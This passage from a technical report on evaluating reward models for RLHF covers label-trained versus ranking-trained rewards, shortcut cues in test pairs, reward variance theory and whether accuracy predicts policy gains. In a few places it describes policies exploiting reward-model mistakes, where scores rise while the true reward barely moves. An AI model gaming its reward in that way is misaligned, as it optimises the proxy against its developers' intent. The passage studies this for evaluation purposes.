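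A label-trained model can learn the original annotators' habits from thousands of gold labels, which would help it most where an ordinary reader disagrees with the annotators. The human results on GLUE lend this explanation some support. GPT-4, like Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers, had to judge without knowing those habits. The crowdworkers agreed with the gold labels most often on SST-2, then on MNLI, MRPC and QQP, and the gaps between the reward models grow in the same order.

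But tasks with low agreement also leave more room for improvement. Label training removes 33% of the ranking-trained models' errors on SST-2, 26% on MNLI, 34% on MRPC and 41% on QQP, so the trend is much weaker when improvement is measured as a share of errors. Human agreement can't explain STS-B either, because the crowdworkers' similarity scores followed the gold scores closely. On that task, the problem with GPT-4's rankings would have to come from the small differences between the sampled scores.

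### Clues in the test pairs

The test pairs favoured the label-trained models, which were trained on pairs built in the same way. Liao and colleagues consider these models immune to objective mismatch because their training objective matches the test criterion. But the match extends to incidental features of the answers as well as to correctness.

The rule for wrong scores adds between 2 and 4 to the gold score and subtracts 5 if the result is above 5. When the gold score is 3 or more, the sum always goes over 5, so the wrong score is always lower than the gold score. When the gold score is 1 or less, the wrong score is always higher. A reward model that simply preferred the higher number, without reading either sentence, would get every pair right when the gold score is 3 or more and every pair wrong when it is 1 or less. If the gold scores were spread evenly from 0 to 5, its accuracy on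 STS-B would be 60%.

The ranking-trained Llama 2 and Mistral models were right on 58.7% and 62.3% of STS-B pairs, which is above chance but within sampling error of what they would get by always choosing the higher score. On AppReviews, always choosing the higher score would get all pairs with three, four or five gold stars right, half of those with two stars and none with one star. If each star rating were equally common, that would give 70% accuracy, close to the ranking-trained models' average of 69.4%. The match may be a coincidence, since the study doesn't give the mix of star ratings in its test. Splitting the results by gold score would show whether the models were using this shortcut.

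In STS-B, the gold scores have only five possible decimal endings, a clue that only the label-trained models had the chance to learn. Suppose a reward model prefers scores with one of these endings and guesses when both scores have one. If the wrong scores have one decimal, half of them can be ruled out by their endings, and the model gets 75% of pairs right. With two decimals, 19 out of 20 can be ruled out, and accuracy is 97.5%. The label-trained models averaged 94.2%. The paper's example of a wrong score, 1.1, has one decimal, but one of its published STS-B answers ends in "1.000", so the format used in the test is uncertain.

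Forced rationales may also contain clues, if GPT-4 used vaguer wording or stock phrases more often when defending wrong labels and the filter didn't remove them. *DynaCF* (2026) lists confidence markers, template-like expressions, length and formatting among the surface cues that reward models learn. Nobody has checked whether the label-trained models relied on any of these cues here.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found that in the mathematics pairs of the first RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, the better answer always put its result in a LaTeX box and the worse one always put it under an "# Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The mathematics was unchanged, so at least 22 points of that model's original score depended on the format.

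A model may not use every surface pattern that predicts a label in its data, so *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests which ones it uses. A language model proposes patterns, and those that predict a label in two separate samples are kept. Small edits then remove a pattern without changing the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier was using the pattern. In MNLI, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns tested, while RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. On sentiment, *UNMASK* found no patterns that the classifiers used. It also found suspicious patterns in RewardBench 2 but did not test whether any reward model relied on them.

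The ranking-trained models' longer training could also have contributed. But memorising the training pairs would probably lower accuracy on all tasks, and there is no obvious reason why accuracy would fall by 38 points on STS-B and only 2 on MR.

### Do reward models notice what changed?

Another possibility is that reward models trained on rankings have trouble relating an answer to the details of the question. Similarity and paraphrase tasks depend on those details, whereas the sentiment of a film review is often clear from a few strong words.

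Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence of this in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. They collected pairs of questions with similar wording but different answers, such as what RAM stands for in computing and what ROM stands for. For each question, the reward model had to score the right answer above the answer to the similar question. Llama models with 7 billion parameters, trained on human rankings from the same datasets, did so 53.6% of the time on average. Three of the researchers, judging 100 examples by majority vote, scored 82.8%. The models' accuracy ranged from 47.7% on summaries to 60.1% on paraphrases of tweets.

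A reversed test kept the answer fixed and compared its score under the two questions. The models got 49.4%. Bradley-Terry training leaves the level of the scores free to vary between questions, so a model could rank answers perfectly and still fail this test. The 53.6% on the original test is stronger evidence of a problem, because that test compared scores under the same question.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran a more drastic check on reward models for mathematics by removing the question. Without a reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved an average of 64.4% of problems across four benchmarks. When a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, the average rose to 66.5%. When it chose without seeing the problems, the average was still 66.1%, so most of the small gain remained.

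The reward model does use the question when it has one, since changing the numbers in a problem affected the scores more than deleting the problem did. A written solution usually repeats the important parts of the problem, so the reward model can often check the reasoning without the original. Rationales also repeat important parts of the text they explain. One of GPT-4's rationales for a film review quotes "weepy" and "bore-athon", and a reader could infer the sentiment from these words alone.

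Newer results on chatbot answers also show that the question affects reward models' scores. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescored answers after replacing every question with the same generic instruction. The correlations between the reward models' average scores per question and the average human ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. These correlations compare average scores across questions, not the ranking of answers to the same question, so they don't contradict the result for mathematics.

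Reward models can also react to edits to the text that shouldn't matter. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading models with 28 kinds of edit that preserved the meaning or at least the correct ranking, including paraphrases, typos and extra spaces around punctuation. Accuracy fell for all types and sizes of model. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 kinds of edit.

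*Reward Auditor* looks for smaller effects that accuracy would miss. For each pair, it takes the probability that the reward model gives to the better answer and subtracts the probability after an edit. If $\Delta$ is this drop, the effect size is

$$e = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta)}{\text{standard deviation}(\Delta)}$$

To check whether the drop could be chance, it randomly flips the signs of the individual drops many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed one. A model fails only if the drop is both statistically significant and larger than a margin set in advance. Both conditions are useful because significance depends on the number of pairs tested. An effect of 0.1 gives a test statistic of 1.0 with 100 pairs, which is well within chance, but 3.2 with 1,000 pairs.

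On chat questions, replacing words in the answers with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of 26 reward models, and translating the answers did the same for 22. Confidence was much steadier on mathematics and code. A model can lose confidence without changing which answer it prefers, but the drops suggest that many models rely partly on particular words.

A model can judge most pairs correctly and still change its ranking when the request is reworded. In the most extreme case in *RMGAP*, a 7-billion-parameter language model got 58.2% of pairs right but kept the same ranking across the three wordings only 1.6% of the time. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found similar instability in vision-language models that judge whether a robot has completed a task. Some models changed their verdict between success and failure on more than half of the recordings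 when the instruction described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse. Dedicated reward models were considerably steadier.

Training can reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

$$\text{loss} = (r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde{y}$ the paraphrase and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the edits lowered the standard model's accuracy from 70.6% to 54.1%. With the penalty, accuracy started lower, at 66.4%, but fell only to 57.7%. To tie the score more closely to the question, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a decoder to reconstruct the question's intent from the answer. They used the decoder's errors to guide the reward model's training,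 which raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%.

These studies make it plausible that wording and style affected the results on the eight tasks. None of them tested the reward models of Liao and colleagues, and most used open-ended chat or mathematics, so they can't show how much of any accuracy gap comes from wording and style.

### A diagnostic procedure

An evaluator can separate the main explanations because they predict different results. In the table, "gap" means the label-trained model's lead on a task such as STS-B. Each column covers the case where only one explanation applies, though in practice several may.

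| Check | Too few mixed-label pairs | Wrong rankings | Clues or familiar test pairs | Too many epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the rankings with gold labels | High agreement | Low agreement where the gap is large | High agreement | High agreement |
| Hide the question | Little above chance | Little above chance | Label-trained model stays accurate | Little above chance |
| Give wrong scores the gold format | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
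| Test on on-policy pairs | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
| Equalise the pair types | Gap shrinks | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Put the gold label first in mixed pairs | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Train both for one epoch | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap shrinks |

The evaluator should check the annotator first, because this needs no training. Among sampled pairs in which only one answer has the gold label, the evaluator counts how often the annotator ranked that answer higher. For graded tasks, the better answer is the one closer to the gold score, and the evaluator should count pairs with small and large differences separately. If GPT-4 agrees with the gold labels on 95% of SST-2 pairs but only 55% of STS-B pairs, the reward model had little chance of learning similarity from GPT-4's rankings.

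**Hiding the question** tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer without it. Since rationales often quote the question, the evaluator should run this test once with rationales and once with only the final labels. In the second version, the model gets only two labels, such as 2.8 and 1.13, so any accuracy well above 50% must come from the labels. If accuracy is high only with rationales, their wording may give the answer away, or they may repeat enough of the question. Showing the answers with a different question of the same type helps distinguish these explanations. A model that still prefers the originally correct answer is probably reacting to its style.

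The wrong scores should be changed in two separate steps. The evaluator first keeps the errors large but gives the wrong scores the same decimals as the gold scores and places them above and below the gold scores equally often at each distance. Results for gold scores near the ends of the scale, where only one direction is possible, should be reported separately. If the label-trained model's lead collapses, it depended on the format. The evaluator then tests near misses, such as scores 0.4 or 0.8 away from the gold score. A decline here is harder to interpret, because the label-trained model never saw such small errors in training and people often disagree about them too, but it does show how far the model's skill extends. A published answer from a label-trained policy gives the carrot sentences a similarity of 1.000, where the gold score is 2.5. One answer proves little, but a test with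 only large errors might not catch this kind of error.

Retesting on on-policy pairs, which come from the fine-tuned policy, removes the label-trained model's advantage of knowing GPT-4's style. But it can also favor the ranking-trained model, which learned from that policy's answers. A third test set, with answers from a language model that supplied neither training set, would be fairer. If the accuracy gap is about the same on all three sets, unfamiliar text is an unlikely cause.

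The evaluator can also retrain the reward model under equal conditions, changing one thing at a time. The roughly 13,800 mixed-label pairs from the seven tasks with known shares are enough to build several training sets of equal size from the same sampled answers. One set could have 10% mixed-label pairs, another 50% and another 90%, all in GPT-4's order. If imbalance is the cause, accuracy on gold-label pairs should rise with the share of mixed-label pairs. The evaluator can then repeat the runs with the gold answer ranked first in every mixed-label pair that contains one, changing nothing else. If accuracy improves, GPT-4's rankings are probably part of the cause. All runs should have the same number of updates, except for a few longer ones to measure the effect of training length.

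Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained reward models with the same settings and found that the new models ranked only 81 to 85% of pairs the same way as the originals. Accuracy may vary much less, since changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong partly cancel, but a single run per version would not show whether a gap of two or three points came from the seed or from the difference between versions.

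### When a gap is evidence of objective mismatch

A gap is weak evidence if it lies within sampling error, as on SST-2 and MR for most base models, or if it changes sign between training runs. Sampling error can't explain the gap on STS-B, so its systematic cause still has to be identified.

The most informative extra measurement is the reward model's accuracy on new rankings by the same annotator, which Liao and colleagues do not publish for their ranking-trained models. If one of these models agreed with 80% of GPT-4's new rankings on STS-B but preferred the gold score only 57% of the time, that would be objective mismatch. Agreement with only 55% of the new rankings would instead point to plain error, perhaps from too little data, a weak base model or too many epochs.

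If accuracy falls because the data has shifted, the reward model ranks the policy's own answers correctly, as judged by both GPT-4 and the gold labels, but does badly on answers from another writer. Wu and colleagues found large drops in accuracy after edits that didn't change the correct ranking, so a shift in style can be enough to lower accuracy.

GPT-4's wrong rankings can come from noise or from a consistent bias. If it ranks two similarity scores almost at random, more rankings would help because random mistakes average out. If it consistently ranks the longer rationale or the higher score first, more rankings would reinforce that bias in the reward model, which is objective mismatch. To tell the two apart, the evaluator can have GPT-4 rank the same answers several times in shuffled order. Rankings that change between attempts suggest noise, and stable rankings that disagree with the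 gold scores suggest mismatch.

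## Whether a more accurate reward model produces a better language model

Developers build reward models to train policies, so an accuracy gap matters only if it changes the policy. Liao and colleagues also tested whether it does. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train two policies from each fine-tuned base model, one with the ranking-trained reward and one with the label-trained reward. They then checked the policies' answers against the gold labels.

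The label-trained rewards led to better policies, by 0.69 points on average. The ranking-trained rewards had barely improved on the fine-tuned models, with an average gain of 0.06 points. The label-trained reward models were about 11 points more accurate, but the resulting policies were less than one point better.

### Accuracy gaps and policy gains

The policy results in this table are averages over the five base models, calculated for this report from the study's figures. "Gain" is the lead of the policy trained with the label-trained reward.

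| Task | Reward accuracy gap | Policy, ranking-trained reward | Policy, label-trained reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3.2 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 0.41 |
| MR | 2.4 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 0.50 |
| AGNews | 6.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 0.34 |
| MNLI | 3.6 | 83.6 | 84.5 | 0.97 |
| MRPC | 7.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 0.69 |
| QQP | 9.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 0.46 |
| AppReviews | 22.2 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 1.46 |
| STS-B | 37.6 | 90.9 | 91.3 | 0.46 |

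(Policy results are percentages of correct labels, except on STS-B, where they are correlations with the gold scores, multiplied by 100. MNLI is the average of its two test sets.)

Most of these tests have about 1,000 questions, so a gain of 0.5 points means about five more correct answers, which could easily be chance for a single policy. But the direction is consistent. The label-trained reward gave the better policy in 34 of 40 comparisons, tied in five, and lost to the ranking-trained reward in one, by a single question.

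The size of the accuracy gap is only weakly correlated with the size of the gain across the eight tasks, at about 0.2. STS-B has by far the largest gap and one of the smaller gains, while MNLI has a small gap and the second-largest gain. The correlation depends heavily on which tasks are included. It rises to 0.74 without STS-B, whose gain is on a different scale from the others, and falls to −0.22 without AppReviews as well. Eight tasks are too few to show whether the relation is weak or absent, but the results don't support the idea that the gain grows in proportion to the gap.

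### How often the policy needs the skill

A reward model can improve the policy's labels only when the policy writes answers with different labels to the same question. On SST-2, where only 5.4% of the sampled pairs had different labels, an accuracy gap of 3.2 points means that the label-trained reward model would correct the ranking of fewer than two pairs in every 1,000 that the policy produces. On AppReviews, with 24.6% and 22.2 points, it would correct about 55. (This assumes that accuracy on the test pairs carries over to sampled pairs, and that one answer in each mixed pair is correct.)

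The share of mixed pairs predicts the gains much better than the accuracy gap does. Over the seven tasks for which Liao and colleagues report the share, its correlation with the gain is 0.88, or 0.87 without AppReviews. The fine-tuned model's error rate predicts the gains about as well, with a correlation of 0.93, or 0.76 without AppReviews. The share and the error rate are themselves correlated, so the data can't show whether the policy improved because the reward model had more chances to correct it or because the policy had more mistakes to correct.

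STS-B doesn't fit this account directly, because almost all of its sampled pairs have different scores. But the label-trained reward model had only learned to reject scores that were at least one point off. Most of the fine-tuned policies' errors were probably smaller than that, so the reward model may have been little help in correcting them.

### Reward variance

Even when a reward model ranks the policy's answers correctly, the policy may learn very slowly from it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that the policy is likely to give to one question:

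$$\text{Var} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers sampled independently from the policy. Accuracy depends on which of two scores is higher, while variance depends on how far apart they are.

Suppose the policy writes only two answers, A and B, and chooses A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training changes $z$ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward:

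$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

If the answers are equally likely and the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, the slope is 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.005. With scores of 1 and 0, it is 0.25. Both reward models rank A above B and so have the same accuracy, but the second one pushes the policy toward A fifty times as hard. (The variance differs by a factor of 2,500, because it squares the difference.)

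Multiplying all scores by fifty would fix this in the two-answer example. In real training, however, the algorithm estimates the slope from a few sampled answers, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that rescaling didn't change their results. Before comparing their reward models, they put them all on a common scale, so that each model's scores had a variance of 1 over all sampled answers to all questions. On this scale, a reward variance of 0.3 means that about 30% of the spread lies between answers to the same question. The rest lies between questions and is useless for training, since the policy can't change which question it gets.

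Their main theorem says that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes at least a time proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is averaged over the training questions, for the policy at the start of training. If it falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. Low variance makes the slope of the objective small, and the proof shows that it also makes the slope's rate of change small, so the slope can't grow quickly. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's scores. Because the result is only a lower limit on the time, high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, or learning in the right direction.

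The theorem implies that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward as slowly as one likes, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The inaccurate one gives one excellent answer a very high score and ranks all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs include the excellent answer, so this reward model gets 0.2% of pairs right. The policy still moves toward the excellent answer, as long as the starting policy sometimes produces it.

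These are constructed extremes, and the proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. But low reward variance also occurs naturally in the label tasks. A perfect reward model for these tasks gives 1 for the gold label and 0 for any other. If the policy writes the gold label 69% of the time on a question, the variance is 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.21. At 96%, it is 0.04. If the policy always writes the same label, right or wrong, the variance is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question, however accurate the reward model is.

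### Experiments with variance and accuracy

Earlier work had already found that more accurate reward models don't necessarily produce stronger language models. Razin and colleagues cite, among others, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Chen, Zhu and colleagues. The variance experiments were meant to explain this finding.

Razin and colleagues used Pythia, a small open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, as the policy. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward, so they could measure accuracy exactly. They trained five reward models on different mixes of on-policy pairs and ready-made pairs from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth from the true reward by shrinking its scores by a factor of 1,000 on half of the questions, which kept every ranking intact but removed almost all the spread in scores on those questions.

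| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, on-policy pairs | Accuracy, UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with shrunken scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For roughly the first pass through the training questions, training on one of the imperfect models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after half a pass. The correlation was −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs.

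The negative correlations overstate the case against accuracy, because the model with shrunken scores was built to be accurate but slow, and with only six models it pulls the correlation down sharply. The case for variance alone is also weaker than 0.83 suggests, since the correlation was 0.26 to 0.41 in four repeats with a smaller Pythia model. A simple average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.94 in the main experiment and 0.29 to 0.89 in the repeats.

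Accuracy also matters more as training goes on and the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached the same true reward with less drift from the starting policy. A reward model with a wide spread is therefore more useful in a short run, but wrong rankings do more harm as training continues.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model, so a reward model that suits one policy may not suit another. Razin and colleagues tested this by training six policies with each of four public reward models. The table shows the reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and, below them, the gain in true reward for each policy.

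| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *(RewardBench score)* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
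| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score was the best choice for four of the six policies, and the one with the lowest score was never the best. But for the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the clear winner had scored 16 points below the leader. High variance isn't enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most. For the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, those scores rose by 0.898, while the true reward rose by only 0.274.

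### Errors that help

A reward model's scoring errors can even speed up learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify these errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on the true reward during training.

One of their simulations has five possible answers. The best is worth 1, a mediocre one is worth 0.8, and the other three are worth −1. The starting policy writes the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50%, and each bad one 15%. In the simplified policy used here, each answer has its own adjustable number, and training raises it at a rate of

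$$\pi(y)\,\left(r(y) - V\right)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability and $V$ is the policy's current average reward. With the true scores, the average is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45, which is 0. The best answer's number rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1, or 0.05, and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. The policy therefore rushes toward the mediocre answer, and once it writes little else, it learns very slowly.

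If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.9. The best answer's number then rises at 0.05 × 1.9, or 0.095, while the mediocre one's falls at 0.05, so the policy moves directly toward the best answer. This reward model would score lower on a pairwise test because it gives the mediocre answer the same reward as the bad ones, yet that error helps the policy learn faster. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

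Other errors hardly matter, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never generates. A wrong score that is below the policy's average usually matters little too, because training still lowers the answer's probability.

The mediocre-answer effect also appears in real language models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two instructions at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other and each earned half a point, the model could get stuck satisfying only the easy one. When only full success earned a point, it learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. For some other pairs, half points worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

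This theory led them to a "harm-aware" accuracy. It counts a pair as acceptable if

$$r(\text{worse}) < \max\{r(\text{better}),\ \bar{V}\}$$

where $\bar{V}$ is the average score of ten answers that the policy itself writes to the question. Say the better answer in a pair scores 0.2, the worse one 0.5, and the policy's own answers average 1.0. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training will move the policy away from both answers.

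### How well accuracy predicts training results

Shang and colleagues also ran one of the largest comparisons so far. They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models on UltraFeedback questions, three times each, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. The rank correlations below are new calculations from their published figures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure's ranking of the reward models exactly matched their ranking by the gains they produced.

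| Policy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on the training questions | Harm-aware accuracy on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B, fine-tuned | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With 13 reward models, a correlation has to be beyond about 0.55 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so only the −0.9 stands out. Six of the 13 also come from the same Skywork series and are hardly independent. Still, the table offers no sign that accuracy on RewardBench 2 would have helped anyone choose among these models. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a reward model with 38.7% accuracy on that benchmark produced a gain of 0.329, while the one with the highest accuracy, 73.9%, produced 0.268. (These accuracies count ArmoRM's preferences as correct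 and leave out the Ties section, so they differ from the official scores.)

The effect of a reward model can depend heavily on the policy it trains. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, a small model, gave the OLMo policy the largest gain of any reward model. But when it was used to train Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, that policy's true reward fell by 1.945, and a GPT judge preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in only 0.9% of comparisons. The reward model's accuracy on the training questions did not indicate this problem, since it ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, an unremarkable result among the 13 reward models. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 was poor, at 46.7%.

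A reward model that stands in for the true reward may share the other models' errors, so human judges provide an important check. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the PPE benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. To find out which measures predict real results, they trained a language model with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies through Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous chatbots. Among top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the human verdicts on the policies.

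The correlation is unstable because it covers only nine reward models and the top ones have similar benchmark scores, but its direction agrees with the results for RewardBench 2. Frick and colleagues blame the way earlier benchmarks produced wrong answers. Those benchmarks often altered a good answer or changed the question, but a policy in training makes different mistakes. For the part of PPE that tests correctness, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question from the same language model and checked them automatically.

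Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, reached a more favourable verdict on accuracy. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the preferences in the training data for each. Each model then served in turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They measured what share of the possible improvement each policy achieved:

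$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained with the imperfect reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy trained with the true reward. If the average true reward starts at 1.0 and reaches 3.0 with $\pi^*$ but 2.2 with $\pi$, then $\pi$ achieves a 60% share of the improvement that $\pi^*$ does.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with this measure when Wen and colleagues trained the policies with PPO. The correlation was 0.75 when they used best-of-n selection, in which the policy stays unchanged and the reward model picks the best of several sampled answers. Reward models with similar accuracy still often led to quite different results.

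The design of Wen's experiment probably explains much of the contrast with the 13 public reward models. Wen's ten models share a base model and differ mainly in how much random noise their training data contained. More noise makes a reward model both less accurate and less useful for training a language model. Public reward models differ in their base models, data and learned biases, so two of them can reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes. Accuracy is therefore likely to be more useful for comparing versions of one's own reward model than for choosing one from a leaderboard.

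### When accuracy is a good guide

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection, where only the order of the scores matters. The higher correlation that Wen and colleagues found for selection is consistent with this.

Accuracy also predicts results better when the test pairs resemble the questions the language model will answer. In Wen and colleagues' selection experiments, accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with results on mathematics questions, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code and safety pairs. The advantage didn't carry over to PPO, where the correlation for mathematics pairs was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of question influence one another during training, because all of them change the same policy.

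A reward model's accuracy on a specialised test can predict later results well. *ToolRM*, which concerns language models that call software tools, reports an average correlation of 0.84 between accuracy on its test and the results of choosing the best of 32 answers. *Personalized RewardBench*, where the better answer is the one that suits a particular user, also reports that accuracy on its pairs predicts later results well.

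In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues advise developers to match the reward model to the policy's model family, because a high score didn't guarantee good training results when the two came from different families. The 13-model comparison supports this only in part. GRM-Llama3.2-3B was the best reward model for both Llama policies, as the advice suggests, but it was also the best for the Qwen policy.

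It is less clear whether the test answers should come from the policy itself. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's answers with answers from the model they were going to train, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for selection, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined a very good answer with a middling one, probably because training soon makes good answers common. For selection, pairs of a middling and a poor answer were more informative. However, Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on ready-made pairs but low accuracy on on-policy pairs worked poorly for training, and that policies tended to exploit them. This is another reason to test on both kinds of pair.

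### What to measure before a full training run

An evaluator should first measure accuracy on the questions that the policy will train on, using both fixed and on-policy pairs. For tasks with gold labels, the evaluator should also report the share of on-policy pairs whose two responses have different labels, because this share limits the effect of a better reward model. If the share is 5%, finding questions on which the policy is unsure may be more useful than making the reward model more accurate.

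Measuring the spread of the scores takes little extra work. Razin and colleagues used 500 questions with ten sampled answers each. From a sample like this, the evaluator can calculate what share of the total variance lies between answers to the same question. On labelled tasks, the evaluator can also separate the spread between labels from the spread between explanations. Suppose seven of ten answers to the Wall Street article give the label "business" and have an average score of 1.0, while three give "world politics" and average 0.4. The difference between labels then contributes 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6², or about 0.076, to the variance. If the ten scores have a variance of 0.30, the labels account for about a quarter of it, and the policy will learn mostly about explanations even though the reward model scores the right label higher.

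The same samples can be used for a selection test. The reward model picks one of the ten answers to each question, and the evaluator compares the picks with the gold labels. Random picks give the policy's accuracy without a reward model, and the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the ten gives the highest accuracy any reward model could reach. The test requires no training, but it ignores the margins between scores, so it can fail to detect a reward model that would train the policy slowly.

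A short training run is the only test that covers everything together, including the algorithm. It should use the intended policy, and the result should be evaluated with something other than the reward model, such as gold labels or human judgments. One run isn't enough, because results can vary widely between runs. When Shang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct three times on a different dataset with the InternLM reward model, the true reward changed by −0.69 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.92.

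The test also needs enough questions to detect gains of the size Liao and colleagues found. If two policies differ in correctness on 3% of questions, it takes about 2,500 questions to distinguish a gain of 0.69 points from chance. Most tasks in the 2024 study had 1,000 or fewer.

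## Rewarding the label, the reasoning or both

On a task with gold labels, a developer can score the policy's label without a reward model, using a short program that rewards a match with the gold label. The program doesn't evaluate the explanation, and it works only for questions that someone has already labelled.

### Paying for the right label

*Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Somayajula and colleagues, tried this on GLUE with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The model had to write its answer between two tags so that a program could find it. A correct class earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. On STS-B, the reward was 2.5 minus the answer's distance from the gold score. If the gold score is 2.8, an answer of 2.6 earns 2.3 and one of 1.1 earns 0.8. An unreadable answer earned −1 on tasks with classes and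 −2.5 on STS-B.

With this reward, PPO reached an average of 84.8 on GLUE, compared with 78.5 for supervised fine-tuning. On STS-B, PPO scored 92.6 and supervised fine-tuning scored 84.7. PPO took about 1.3 times as much computing time in total.

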